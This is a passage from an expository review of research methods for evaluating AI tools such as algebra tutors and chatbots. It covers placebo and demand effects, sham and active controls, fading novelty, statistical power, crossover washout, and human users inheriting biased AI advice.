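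Von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity may also matter. People have used a mouse for years and can see at once whether they have hit a target, but it is hard to judge whether a word puzzle was easier than it would otherwise have been. If this explanation is right, belief should distort ratings most where users get little feedback, as is often the case with advice, writing and emotional support.

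Belief did improve performance in the keyboard experiment, which remains an exception. Typists can choose to concentrate harder, and they could infer from "research-based" that the researchers have a stake in the keyboard. Neither explanation is complete, since people can also concentrate harder on clicking a mouse. For a short task, it seems safest to expect belief in AI to raise predictions a lot, ratings sometimes and performance slightly if at all. The effect could be different over a term of homework, because pupils who trust an AI tutor may spend more hours with it, and none of these experiments gave people that choice.

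### Sham AI and active controls

Researchers can measure the AI placebo effect by comparing results with a sham system to results with no help. To evaluate a real product, they have to compare it with a sham. When Kosch and colleagues searched a large computing library for research on placebos, they found only four studies that had made this comparison between a real product and a sham.

A sham control would be feasible if the school's tutor worked in the background, choosing each pupil's next exercise. The school would build a second version with the same screens that chose exercises at random, and tell pupils using either version that an AI was choosing. Before they started, it would ask them how much they expected to improve, to check that expectations were the same in both groups. Suppose pupils then averaged 64 with ordinary homework, 65 with the sham and 68 with the real tutor. Belief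 and newness would account for 1 of the 4 points and the tutor's choices for the other 3. That split is right only if belief adds as much to the real tutor's effect as to the sham's, which may not be true if pupils who trust the tutor also make better use of it.

A sham chatbot is much harder to build, because the conversation is what the trial is testing. A pupil who asks for help with a step and gets a canned hint will notice within minutes that something is wrong. For the same reason, researchers can rarely blind participants in a chatbot trial, meaning keep them from knowing which group they are in. Pupils given a worksheet know they are not using a chatbot, whereas a sugar pill can look exactly like the drug. Long deceptions are also hard to justify ethically. Volunteers may forgive an hour's deception once the researchers explain it, but a school could hardly tell pupils for a year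 that an AI was helping them when it was not.

An active control avoids the deception by giving the control group something real that is equally new and attractive but lacks the feature being tested. To find out whether step-by-step tutoring helps, the school could give one group the tutor and the other the same chatbot instructed to answer questions directly. Pupils would know they had a chatbot but not which version the school favoured. The trial of warm and cold chatbots described earlier had this structure. The school should still check that pupils expect similar benefits from both versions, because if one looks better, expectations could again explain any difference between the groups.

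An active control narrows the question a trial can address. If both chatbots raise scores by 4 points, the trial will find no difference between them, and the school will not learn whether either is better than ordinary homework. To find out, it needs a third group without a chatbot, but the comparison with that group will again include the effects of belief and novelty.

Many trials instead use a waiting list, in which the control group gets the system after the trial ends. This is cheap, denies nobody the system permanently, and accounts for changes that would have happened anyway, such as pupils improving over the term. But only the treatment group has a new tool, a reason to expect improvement and someone to thank for it. Pupils on the list may put off seeking help because they know it is coming, and in one chatbot trial the waiting-list group lost motivation. A difference between the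 groups therefore shows that getting the system had some effect compared with waiting for it, but gives little idea of how much the AI itself contributed.

Even when participants know which group they are in, other people in the trial don't have to know. Teachers can mark the algebra tests without knowing who used the tutor. Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 experiment by Doyen and colleagues that tested whether words associated with old age make people walk more slowly. Participants walked more slowly or faster depending on which result the experimenter expected. An interviewer who neither built the tutor nor knows which pupils used it has fewer expectations to pass on.

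### Asking about expectations and hiding the hypothesis

Measuring expectations is cheaper than building a sham. It works best before random assignment, when researchers can ask every pupil how much they expect an AI tutor to help them. If the tutor later benefits sceptics as much as enthusiasts, belief probably explains little of its effect. If only enthusiasts benefit, belief is one explanation, but enthusiasts may also be better with computers or more willing to practise.

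Asking pupils about their expectations is still useful after assignment, for checking that two versions of a product raise equal hopes. But by then the treatment has already affected the answers, so researchers shouldn't simply adjust the results for them. If pupils have high hopes because the tutor's first screen explains algebra well, for example, the adjustment could remove part of the tutor's real effect. Asking pupils whether they expect to do better with the tutor also reveals what the trial is about, which is the kind of cue Orne described. The school could ask a random half of the pupils this question and see whether their later answers differ from everyone else's.

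Researchers can also hide the hypothesis. Sometimes a neutral script is enough, like the one Dell and colleagues used when the interviewer claimed neither video as their own. Other researchers give participants a false purpose, for example by telling pupils that the school is testing its new tablets. This deception raises ethical objections, and it may not work if pupils form their own theory about the study. The purpose of a chatbot trial is especially hard to hide because half the participants have just been given a chatbot.

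At the end of a study, researchers often ask participants what they thought it was about and exclude those who guessed. Corneille and Lush cite good evidence against relying on this. Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start of a study and interviewed them afterwards, and none admitted knowing it. Participants trying to be good subjects may think the researcher wants people who don't know the hypothesis. A detailed question can also cause the opposite error by suggesting a hypothesis that never occurred to the participant during the study. The same caution applies to what Kloft and colleagues' participants said about whether they had believed in the AI.

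Orne proposed another check, called a quasi-control, in which researchers describe the trial to people outside it and ask how they would respond. If pupils who have never seen the tutor predict the same rise in confidence that its users report, the users' reports add little evidence that the tutor caused the rise. The reports could still be true, since people can correctly predict a real effect.

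### Putting bounds on demand

De Quidt and colleagues tell participants the hypothesis instead of hiding it. They tell some participants that they expect people who read these instructions to do more than they normally would, and tell others that they expect less. If these messages influence participants more than any hint already in the study, behaviour without demand effects should lie between the two results.

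For the algebra trial, the school would randomly assign different messages to pupils within both the tutor group and the control group. Suppose it measures test scores and how much pupils enjoy algebra on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Outcome and group | Average when the message asks for less | Average with no message | Average when the message asks for more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, tutor | 67 | 68 | 69 |
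| Test score, control | 63.5 | 64 | 64.5 |
| Enjoyment, tutor | 58 | 66 | 72 |
| Enjoyment, control | 54 | 60 | 65 |

To find the smallest effect consistent with the data, the school takes the tutor group's average when the message asks for less and subtracts the control group's average when it asks for more. For test scores that is 67 − 64.5, or 2.5 points. Reversing the messages gives the largest, 69 − 63.5, or 5.5 points. The ordinary estimate of 4 points might be too high or too low, but demand alone can't explain it. For enjoyment, the ordinary estimate is 6 points and the bounds run from 58 − 65 to 72 − 54, or from −7 to 18. The school could not tell whether the tutor made algebra more enjoyable. (These bounds allow only for demand. Sampling error would widen both ranges.)

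De Quidt and colleagues tried the method in seven online experiments with about 19,000 people and 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money and making a risky investment. Responses to the two messages differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, and by 0.6 when stronger messages told people "you will do us a favor" by doing more or less. In one task, people pressed two keys alternately for ten minutes, with or without pay for each press. The bounds on the effect of pay were 0.67 and 0.75 standard deviations with the mild messages and 0.23 and 1.21 with the strong ones, so pay clearly increased effort even under the most cautious assumptions.

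The method depends on people complying with the messages rather than defying them. In a test of the strong wording, about 65% of participants moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change and only 5% did the opposite. The method also depends on the messages outweighing the hints already in a trial, which is harder to confirm. De Quidt and colleagues conclude that demand is probably modest in typical experiments, but theirs were anonymous online tasks in which nobody was presenting an invention. In Bangalore, the share of drivers who preferred the worse video rose from 8% to 54% when the foreign interviewer claimed it as their own. That rise is roughly one standard deviation, larger than the average effect of even the strong messages. A trial in which developers interview their own users should therefore use the strong wording, and may find that the bounds are too wide to be helpful.

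Instead of recruiting extra groups, researchers can save money by repeating a few questions at the end of a study with a message saying what they hope to find. De Quidt and colleagues tried this with two tasks and got results similar to those from separate groups. The method suits ratings better than learning, because a message before the final test can change how hard pupils try that day but not how much homework they did in the previous month to please the school.

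### Does demand fade?

Belief in a tool, like novelty, can weaken with use, because people see how well the tool works. In Kloft and colleagues' experiment, participants rated how much faster they would be with the AI on a scale where 50 meant no difference. The average fell from 62 before the session to 55 after it, so more than half of the expected advantage disappeared in about 70 minutes. Kosch and colleagues' participants kept believing in the sham, but they had less evidence of how well it worked. With a real AI tutor, pupils' beliefs should move towards what they can see for themselves, and may last longest where they can see little.

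Experience does not correct the wish to please in the same way, because pupils learn nothing new from using the tutor about what the school hopes to find, and each questionnaire reminds them of it. Asking about the same feeling every week also suggests that it ought to change. This may partly explain why closeness to the chatbot rose in every group of the five-day trial described earlier, where people answered questions about it five times.

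Over a long trial, demand could grow as participants get to know the research staff, or shrink as they tire of the questions and stop thinking about what the answers mean. The experiments in this section can't show which happens, because they lasted from a few minutes to little more than an hour. The effect of being observed probably depends on the method of recording. People may forget about software that silently logs their homework, but they are unlikely to forget about a weekly interview.

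A school could measure this by asking some randomly chosen pupils for ratings every week and others only at the start and end of the year. If the weekly group rated the tutor higher at the end, the repeated questionnaires would be a likely cause. The school could also attach de Quidt and colleagues' messages to a few questions, in week 1 for some pupils and in week 30 for others. If the messages changed answers as much in week 30 as in week 1, pupils would still be willing to tell the school what it wanted to hear long after the tutor had stopped being new.

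## How long a trial must run, and how to detect a fading effect

How long a trial must run depends on how quickly early reactions fade and how quickly people learn to use the system. Researchers rarely know either speed in advance, but they can use a simple model to estimate how wrong a short trial would be under different assumptions and to identify which extra measurements would reveal the error.

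### A model of a changing effect

Suppose that a system's effect, t weeks after people start using it, is

E(t) = L + N·exp(−t/τ) − G·exp(−t/λ)

L is the lasting effect. N is the boost from novelty on the first day, and τ (tau) sets how fast it fades, with 37% left after τ weeks. G is the benefit people miss at first because they haven't yet learned to use the system, and λ (lambda) sets how fast they learn. As the weeks pass, the novelty and learning terms shrink towards zero, leaving only L.

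An algebra tutor might have a lasting effect of 0.20 standard deviations, a novelty boost of 0.40 and a τ of three weeks. If pupils have nothing to learn about using it, G is zero and the effect on the first day is 0.60. A school that averages its measurements over the first two weeks will report 0.49, nearly two and a half times the lasting effect. A twelve-week average is still too high, at 0.30, because it includes the inflated early weeks. A single reading at week twelve gives 0.21, but it uses less data, so chance affects it more. Averaging only the last four weeks gives 0.22 and is a reasonable compromise.

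If the school can tolerate an error of 0.02, it has to wait τ·ln(N/0.02) weeks for the novelty boost to fall that low. Here that is 3·ln(20), or about nine weeks. Doubling the boost would add only about two weeks, whereas doubling τ would double the wait to eighteen. The school therefore needs to know how fast the boost fades much more than how large it is.

Novelty and learning can also cancel out. If N equals G and τ equals λ, the measured effect stays flat even though pupils are losing interest and gaining skill. A short trial then happens to get the lasting effect right, but it gets it wrong when the two speeds differ. Suppose a tutor's lasting effect is 0.50. Novelty initially adds 0.10 and fades with a τ of three weeks, while 0.40 of the lasting benefit has to be learned, with a λ of twelve weeks. The measured effect is 0.20 on the first day, 0.21 after two weeks and 0.24 after four.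 A school would probably report a small, steady benefit, less than half the eventual one.

Now suppose that novelty adds 0.40 at first and fades with a τ of twelve weeks, pupils gain 0.10 from learning with a λ of three weeks, and the lasting effect is zero. The readings are 0.30, 0.29 and 0.26, which look almost as steady even though the tutor has no benefit in the long run.

When novelty fades fast and learning is slow, the model can produce a dip followed by a recovery, like the one in the 14-week study of gamified learning. But it has no term for problems that build up, such as the complex code that followed the adoption of Cursor, or for novelty that arrives more than once.

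### What a month of ratings leaves open

In the four-week trial of warm and cold chatbots, the warm chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. The change in the lead over time could have followed at least three different curves that fit those two numbers.

| Shape of the decline | Lead at conversation 10 | Lead at conversation 20 | Lead at conversation 60 |
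|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 7.7 | 4 | −10.7 |
| Exponential fall to zero | 6.8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Exponential fall to a plateau of 3 points | 6.0 | 4 | 3.0 |

The straight line that Kirk and colleagues fitted summarizes the month reasonably well but is a poor forecast, because it puts the cold chatbots ahead from the seventh week and nearly 11 points ahead by the twelfth. The two exponential curves are more believable, and they differ by less than a point throughout the trial. For comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the average lead over the month was 5.4 to 9.5 points.

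A change within the same people is easier to measure than that average, so refitting the ratings with curves might rule out some plateaus, but it probably wouldn't distinguish a plateau of 1 point from a fall to zero. The lasting appeal of warmth could therefore be nothing or most of the 4 points that remained. Eight more weeks of conversations would have separated the two exponential curves by 2.5 points.

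A month was long enough for at least one other outcome to stabilize. People with warm chatbots saw them as more like a friend and less like a tool, by 14.5 points, and this difference did not detectably change after the first weekly questionnaire. People who discussed emotional topics felt more comfortable sharing personal thoughts than people who discussed policy, but that difference grew from 4.2 points in the first week to 9.3 in the fourth.

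### Testing whether the gap changes

Researchers usually test for a changing effect by adding a time-by-treatment interaction to their statistical model. In its simplest form, this is the change in the treatment group's average minus the change in the control group's. Suppose a group using an AI tutor averages 68 after two weeks and 69 after two months, while the control group goes from 64 to 67. The tutor group gained 1 point and the control group 3, so the interaction is −2. The tutor's advantage has halved from 4 points to 2, even though the tutor group's average rose.

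Sadeghi and colleagues built their estimator for Microsoft's online tests on this subtraction. On the news homepage with the swapped mail button, daily total clicks were too noisy to tell by eye whether the effect was fading, because the first day's confidence interval overlapped those of almost every other day. The team split each user's time in the test into two halves, subtracted the early gap from the late one, and found a statistically significant decline (p < 0.01).

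They also describe a test with about 300,000 users in each group. The first time people in the treatment group opened an app after an update, they saw a special page about the changes instead of the regular page. Over the first three days, the treatment group had 5.07% fewer views of the regular page than the control group. By the third week, the estimated loss was 1.23%, which could be due to chance. The estimator detected a change in the effect during the first week and none in the second or third. The team concluded that the special page had no long-term impact, which is plausible for something people saw once.

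If an effect is still changing when a test ends, Sadeghi and colleagues suggest fitting an exponential curve to estimate where it will level off. In a simulation, this method recovered the true rate of decline almost exactly. But the simulated novelty effect had a τ of three days and the test ran for fourteen, so less than 1% of the initial boost was left to extrapolate. The simulated effect was also designed to follow an exponential curve. The month of chatbot ratings covered only one or two multiples of τ, depending on which exponential curve is right, so extrapolating from it would be much riskier.

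An interaction measures any change in the gap, whatever caused it. The tutor's advantage might shrink because the control group has started revising for exams, or because more control pupils have started using chatbots of their own. Online tests have a similar problem when people delete their cookies, the small files that identify a browser. These people can then be counted as new users and assigned to the other group. This mixing shrinks the gap between the groups, just as fading novelty would. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) list unstable cookies among several reasons why a trend in a long test may not be real, in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*.

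The day a test starts can also create what looks like a novelty effect. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) describes an algorithm that detects novelty effects by fitting two curves to each test's daily results. One falls by about half in a week, and the other by three quarters overnight. The algorithm found novelty effects in many tests, mostly ones whose designers had not expected any. Big redesigns, notifications and recommendations from a small pool were especially prone to them. But some tests that began on a weekend showed much the same pattern, presumably because people use the product differently on working days. A trial that compares whole weeks avoids this problem, but exams can still distort its results.

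### Comparing newcomers with experienced users

Staggered starts control for the time of year more directly. The school could randomly assign pupils to get the tutor in September, in January or not at all, and then compare results in late January. The two tutor groups have the same tutor and the same exams ahead of them, and differ only in how long they have used it. If the January starters score 4 points higher that week than pupils without the tutor, and the September starters score 2 points higher, four more months of use have reduced the tutor's effect by 2 points.

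September starters have had four more months of tutoring, so they might do better on a general algebra test even if the tutor now bores them. Better measures would be the time pupils spend on optional exercises, or how much they learn about a topic that begins that week. January starters may also have watched their classmates use the tutor for months, which would make it less new to them than it was to the September group. The comparison also shows only the net effect of experience, so fading novelty could still hide growing skill.

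*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a more extreme version, which a Google team used to test whether people become more or less willing to click on search ads after months of seeing better or worse ones. One group of users saw a changed selection of ads throughout. Each day, the team also showed the changed ads to a fresh random sample from a large pool of people who otherwise saw the usual ones. Both groups saw the same kind of ads on the same day, so the team could attribute any difference in clicking to the first group's longer experience.

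In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found that after ten changes to the ads system, people's willingness to click drifted towards a new level along roughly exponential curves, at similar speeds. They trace the drift to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. This gives some support for the shape of the model above, but it may not extend to AI tutors, since they found changes to a page's design much harder to model than changes to the ads.

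Testing a new sample of users each day can reveal a novelty effect only if those users are compared with a group that keeps the change. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) shows that drawing new users every day gives a more precise estimate than following the same number of users for several days, but recommends this only to experimenters who don't need to detect learning. With a new sample each day, hardly anyone has time to get used to the system, so a month of data amounts to about thirty estimates of the first day's effect.

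Staggered starts also need more participants. Sadeghi and colleagues compare the variance (the squared uncertainty) of two estimates of how much the effect has changed. With n people divided equally among k groups, the staggered comparison has a variance of 2kσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the measure itself. Their own estimator, which follows two groups over time, has a variance of 8(1−ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a person's results at two times. With 14 groups and a correlation of 0.5, the staggered design would need seven times as many people for the same precision. The school's design has only three groups, so it would need 1.5 times as many, which seems worthwhile to remove the influence of calendar time.

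### Run-in periods and post-periods

During a run-in period, people use the system before the measurements that count begin. In the worked example, an eight-week trial without a run-in would give an average effect of 0.34. Leaving out the first four weeks lowers this to 0.26, which removes more than half of the error. The run-in would have to last nine weeks to bring the error below 0.02 from the first counted day.

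The school should assign pupils to groups before the run-in. If everyone tried the tutor first, the control group would lose it, and the trial would compare continued use with withdrawal. The school should also keep measuring during the run-in, even though those results don't count towards the main estimate. Otherwise it can't tell whether the early reactions had ended before the main trial began.

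After showing two groups different ads for a long time, Hohnhold and colleagues added a post-period in which both groups saw the same ads. Any difference that remained had to come from what people had experienced before. The team needed the post-period because the immediate effect of changing the ads was usually much larger than the slow change in people's habits. A small seasonal shift in the immediate effect could therefore hide the change they were looking for, and they found it "basically impossible" to correct for such shifts by statistical modelling.

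The main drawback of a post-period is that results arrive only after the treatment ends, and treatment in Google's studies usually lasted about three months. The results still led Google to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, whereas a short test might suggest that more ads bring in more money.

The school could adapt the method by giving everyone the tutor at the end of the term. Experienced pupils and newcomers would then use the same tutor in the same weeks. Copying Google's method exactly would mean taking the tutor away from everyone. That would be a useful test of what pupils can do without it after a term of use, but it would not show whether the tutor's own effect has faded.

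### Why a change is harder to detect than an effect

A trial can be large enough to detect an effect but too small to detect that the effect has halved. If the school's 400 pupils are split evenly into two groups and scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, the estimated gap between the groups on any one test has a standard error of 1.6 points, which is roughly how far chance tends to move it. A gap of 4 points is 2.5 standard errors from zero, so chance would rarely produce it.

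If pupils' scores on the two tests have a correlation of 0.5, the change in the gap also has a standard error of 1.6 points. If the gap halves, the change is 2 points, or 1.25 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 1, so the school could not rule out that the tutor's advantage had grown. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect, the school needs about 500 pupils for the 4-point gap and about 2,000 for the 2-point change, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed.

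A more consistent measure makes a fading effect easier to detect. The standard error of the change falls to 1.0 point if the correlation between the two tests is 0.8, and rises to 2.3 if there is no correlation. Testing more often also helps, as in the chatbot trial, where each person could give twenty ratings.

Many studies that report a stable effect are far smaller than this. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026), 29 doctors and medical students in Portugal tested an AI assistant that searches medical literature and answers clinical questions. They used it on five working days within two weeks and could rate it each day from 1 to 5. The average rating for saving time was 4.26 on the first day and 4.33 on the fifth. Neither this rating nor a similar one for help with clinical decisions showed a significant trend, and the abstract describes the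 ratings as stable.

Only ten participants gave ratings on all five days, and the trend test used only those ten. Ratings for saving time had a standard deviation of about one point on the first day. If the standard deviation stayed the same and ratings on the first and last days had a correlation of 0.5, comparing those two days with ten people would reliably detect only a fall of about one point or more. A fall of one point would take the average from clear approval most of the way to indifference. The trial could easily have missed a fall of half a point.

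The daily averages, which include everyone who answered, are no better evidence of stability, because the number answering fell from 27 on the first day to 12 on the last. The spread of the ratings also roughly halved between the third and fourth days, as would happen if the least satisfied people had stopped answering.

Corga da Silva and colleagues, who all work for the assistant's developer, say their result can't rule out a novelty effect over a longer period. Nearly all the participants who described their habits already used other clinical decision tools several times a week, so this kind of help was not new to them, although the product was. The study also had no control group, so even a perfectly flat trend would have shown only that participants' opinions held steady for five days.

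To show that an effect is stable, researchers have to decide in advance how large a decline would matter, then show that the confidence interval excludes a decline that large. If the school can accept losing up to 1 point of the tutor's advantage, it can call the effect stable only if the whole interval for the change lies above −1. An interval from −5 to 1 fails that test, even though the change is not statistically significant.

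### How long health chatbot studies last

*The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change* (Fu, Burns and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 43 studies of text-based chatbots designed to help people exercise, stop smoking, manage stress or change other habits. In ten of them, people used the chatbot only once. In total, 27 studies lasted four weeks or less. Only eight lasted at least nine weeks, the time novelty would take to fade in the worked example, and three ran for 24 weeks or longer.

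The review contradicts itself about whether longer use brings additional benefits. Its abstract calls the findings inconsistent, while its discussion describes consistent evidence of such benefits. The figures support the abstract. Only four of the 33 studies that measured health behaviour provide evidence on the question.

One of those four followed middle-aged and older adults without a control group. Physical activity had improved by 0.32 standard deviations after six weeks and 0.39 after twelve, while the change in weight went from −0.06 to −0.07. All of these changes are measured from the start of the study, so nearly all the improvement came in the first six weeks. That would fit a novelty effect at least as well as a benefit that grows with use, but the chatbot may also have kept helping people maintain their new habits.

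A 48-week randomised trial measured activity halfway through and at the end. The estimate was −0.14 at the halfway point (confidence interval about −1.4 to 1.1) and 0.06 at the end (about −0.9 to 1.0). These intervals are so wide that the trial provides almost no evidence about a trend.

For smoking, Fu and colleagues compare two separate trials. The odds of quitting with a chatbot were 1.01 times those in the control group in the 48-week trial, which is practically no difference, and 0.84 times in a 24-week one. Both intervals include a benefit and a harm. The trials also tested different chatbots on different people, so duration is only one of many possible reasons their results differ. An earlier meta-analysis that Fu and colleagues cite found no significant difference by duration for physical activity or for eating fruit and vegetables.

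The review therefore can't show whether the benefits of health chatbots grow or fade. Its search for studies ended in March 2024, almost two years before publication, and more than half of the chatbots ran on platforms such as Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson. Most of these chatbots used conventional software, which allowed much more limited conversation than current language models do.

### When the model changes during the trial

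In any long trial of AI, the product may be out of date by the time the results arrive. A school that waits a year for a reliable result may learn the lasting effect of an AI tutor that is no longer sold. If the developer updates the tutor during the trial, the result is an average over several versions. Long and colleagues include bugs and updates among the main practical obstacles to long studies of AI tools. Researchers can freeze the model, log its changes or randomise participants again at each update.

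Freezing a model means giving participants the same version throughout the trial. Kirk and colleagues did this with their steered versions of Llama, so changes to the software can't have caused the ratings of warm and cold chatbots to converge. They acknowledge that the model was far smaller than the leading systems of the time. Freezing can also create a false trend that looks like habituation, because participants who use better chatbots at home may gradually think less of the one in the trial. Comparing two frozen versions removes much of this problem, provided that using better chatbots lowers participants' opinions of both equally.

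Logging is cheaper and lets the product change as it would in ordinary use. The school would record which version produced each conversation and check whether the tutor's advantage jumped after an update. But if every pupil gets the update on the same day, the jump could also come from a new topic or a school holiday. Logging works better when pupils start on different dates, because new and experienced users then have the same version on any given date.

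To measure the effect of the update, the school could give the new version to a random half of the tutor group immediately and to the rest a month later. During that month, the difference between the halves is the effect of the update, including any excitement about it. The developer would have to keep the old version running, and the trial would need many more pupils. With 100 in each half, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.3 points, so the school could reliably detect only improvements of about 6 points or more, which is larger than the tutor's entire effect in the original trial.

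Regular updates also change what counts as the lasting effect. Suppose the developer releases an update every six weeks, and each one brings a novelty boost of 0.20 that fades with a τ of three weeks. These boosts would eventually add an average of 0.10 to the tutor's effect, for as long as the releases continued and pupils kept finding them exciting. A trial with a frozen model would not measure this, even if it ran for a year.

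## Crossover trials, washout and the withdrawal of AI

Trials need hundreds of pupils partly because pupils differ so much from one another. A crossover trial, in which each participant gets both conditions in random order, needs fewer because it compares people with themselves. Half the school's pupils might use the algebra tutor in October and do ordinary homework in November, while the other half do the reverse. But what pupils learn from the tutor in October may still raise their scores in November. Researchers call this carryover, and they often leave a gap between the conditions, known as a washout, to let it fade.

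### Fewer pupils, but a new source of error

In a parallel trial, which splits n pupils between two separate groups, the estimated effect has a variance of 4σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the scores. In a crossover it is 2(1−ρ)σ²/n, where ρ is the correlation between a pupil's scores in the two periods. The variance is lower because each pupil supplies two results instead of one, and because comparing pupils with themselves removes lasting differences in ability. If ρ is 0.5, the crossover needs a quarter as many pupils. With a standard deviation of 16 points, a crossover with 100 pupils would give the school a standard error of 1.6 points. A parallel trial would need 400 pupils for the same precision.

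To estimate the effect, the school subtracts each pupil's score without the tutor from their score with it. It averages these differences within each group, then takes the midpoint of the two averages. If November's test is 2 points easier, the tutor looks 2 points worse in one group and 2 points better in the other, so the error cancels. Carryover cancels only if it is the same in both orders. The table assumes that pupils average 64 without the tutor and that the tutor adds 4 points while they use it.

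| What persists into the second month | Tutor first | Tutor second | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 68, then 64 | 64, then 68 | (4 + 4)/2 = 4 |
| A gain of 3 points after either condition | 68, then 67 | 64, then 71 | (1 + 7)/2 = 4 |
| A gain of 3 points after the tutor only | 68, then 67 | 64, then 68 | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 |
| A loss of 2 points after the tutor only | 68, then 62 | 64, then 68 | (6 + 4)/2 = 5 |

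When pupils use the AI tutor first and then work without it, their scores in the second period are the comparison for the first. If they remember algebra that the tutor taught them, those later scores rise and the trial underestimates the tutor's benefit. The trial overestimates the benefit if pupils have come to depend on the tutor and do worse without it.

The school could look for unequal carryover by adding each pupil's two scores. In the third row, the tutor-first group totals 135 and the other group 132, and the difference of 3 is the carryover. But this compares different pupils again, so with 100 pupils it has a standard error of about 5.5 points, and the school would usually miss a carryover of 3 points. The school could also use only October's scores, which carryover can't affect, but it would then have a parallel trial with only 100 pupils and a standard error of 3.2 points.

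### Why a skill has no half-life

Drug researchers can often base the washout on how fast the body clears the drug. If half of it disappears every eight hours, about 3% remains after 40 hours. Some bodily responses also pass quickly. *Acute Effects of Interrupting Prolonged Sitting on Glucose, Insulin and Lipid Metabolism*, a review of single-day experiments, counts a washout of at least 72 hours as adequate.

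Even in medicine, researchers often report too little about carryover. *The Method Quality of Cross-Over Studies Involved in Cochrane Systematic Reviews* assessed 139 crossover trials and judged the risk of bias from carryover to be low in only 48 and unclear in 81.

Skills don't fade at a fixed rate. A pupil who learned from the tutor to check answers by substituting them back into the equation may forget the method by Christmas or use it for life, and ordinary homework during the washout may even strengthen it. *Memory Effects and Experimental Design* (Haygood and Evans, 2018) states that most forgetting happens within the first month and then levels off, so a second month of waiting achieves much less than the first.

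### Radiologists who read the same images twice

Memory of test items is the best-studied kind of carryover, because researchers often ask radiologists to read the same images with and without AI. A radiologist who remembers a tumour from the first reading may find it in the second whether or not the AI points it out.

The usual gap of four weeks has a regulatory basis in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), non-binding guidance on software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images, recommends at least four weeks between readings of the same cases. The agency adds that a longer gap may be advisable, and it asks companies for data to support any other gap. If doctors are meant to consult the software only after reaching their own conclusion, the guidance allows both readings in one session, as in normal use.

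Washout periods vary between studies. Radiologists waited at least four weeks in *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. Emergency doctors comparing monitors waited one week in *The Hidden Variable in Radiological Accuracy*, and neuroradiologists waited more than six months in *Bringing light to the reading room*.

Haygood and Evans describe several tests of how long such memories last. In one, 24 radiologists tried to tell old chest X-rays from new ones after one to three days and were right 67% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. In another, 12 radiologists recognised 72% of a varied set of bone and joint images immediately, but did no better than chance after an average of 50 days. Four weeks falls between these two intervals, so neither experiment tests it directly. Haygood and Evans judge three or four weeks "most likely adequate"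 and anything beyond seven weeks probably unnecessary.

In *Do physicians remember cases?*, Brunyé, Konold and colleagues tested much longer gaps. Their 48 trainee pathologists were no faster, more confident or more at ease with slides they had seen 9 to 39 months earlier than with new ones. They recommend a gap of at least nine months, but they tested no shorter gap, so the study can't show that four weeks is too short.

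Memory may also affect a reading without the reader noticing. Haygood and Evans recount that Kallergi had two readers interpret whole-body scans and later reinterpret them with detailed extra scans of the head and neck. The readers did the second round within two days and insisted that they hadn't remembered the first. Their results barely changed. When they repeated the second round a month later, the results differed significantly from both earlier sets. The short gap may therefore have hidden the effect of the extra scans, although there were only two readers and their standards could have shifted over the month. In the study of chest X-rays, by contrast, radiologists were no more consistent on images they recognised than on the rest.

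Haygood and Evans consider it more important to vary the order of the conditions than to leave a long gap between them, because memory then helps each condition equally often. With AI, the help may not be equal. Suppose the software marks a small tumour that a radiologist would have missed. If the radiologist remembers it at the later unaided reading, that reading improves. A radiologist who starts unaided and misses the tumour has nothing useful to remember. The carryover is then unequal, as in the third row of the table, and the trial underestimates the AI's benefit. Using different but equally difficult images in each period would avoid the problem but require more images.

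### Errors that people learn from an AI

New test items don't prevent carryover if people have learned a new way of working. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023), volunteers diagnosed a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells by judging which colour was more common. A simulated AI gave good advice on most images but was always wrong about those with 40% dark and 60% light cells. In the third experiment, 98 people classified 40 images with the AI and then 40 without it, while 99 did the reverse. They could see on screen when the AI was off.

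| Order | Errors on the misleading type, first 40 images | Errors on the misleading type, next 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then no AI | 37% | 33% |
| No AI, then AI | 7% | 37% |

In the first period, the AI raised the error rate by 30 percentage points. A standard crossover analysis would average the 4-point difference in the group that used the AI first with the 30-point difference in the group that used it second, giving 17 points. This would understate the harm by nearly half, because people in the first group kept making the AI's errors after it was withdrawn. Practising alone first did not protect people in the second group, who made just as many errors when they began using the AI.

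The learned bias also affected how people classified images on which the AI had never given advice. During the unaided period, participants saw five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells. On average, people who had already used the AI classified 3.72 of the five in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.65 among people who had not.

Carryover differed greatly between two similar experiments. In the second experiment, people made errors on 35% of the misleading images with the AI and 18% after it was switched off, while a group that never had it made errors on about 5% throughout. Less than half of the extra errors persisted, compared with nearly all in the third experiment. A washout length that works in one study therefore may not work in the next.

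Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but the unaided images came straight after the aided ones, so the bias might have disappeared by the next day. A mistaken rule might also survive a month without use and then disappear after a few minutes of practice with feedback.

### Expectations formed in the first period

The first condition can also change what people expect of the second. A pupil who has had instant hints from an AI tutor for a month may find ordinary homework tedious and rate it lower than a pupil who hasn't yet tried the tutor. A washout is unlikely to remove this effect, so ratings from the first period are probably a better guide to how people feel about each condition on its own.

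*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the closest evidence, using the same diagnostic task. Some students read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, and others that it was right 80% of the time. Although the two statements are equivalent, students who read about errors followed fewer of the AI's mistakes and carried less of its bias into the unaided phase. A general warning about AI errors also helped, though people with the AI still made more errors than people who worked alone.

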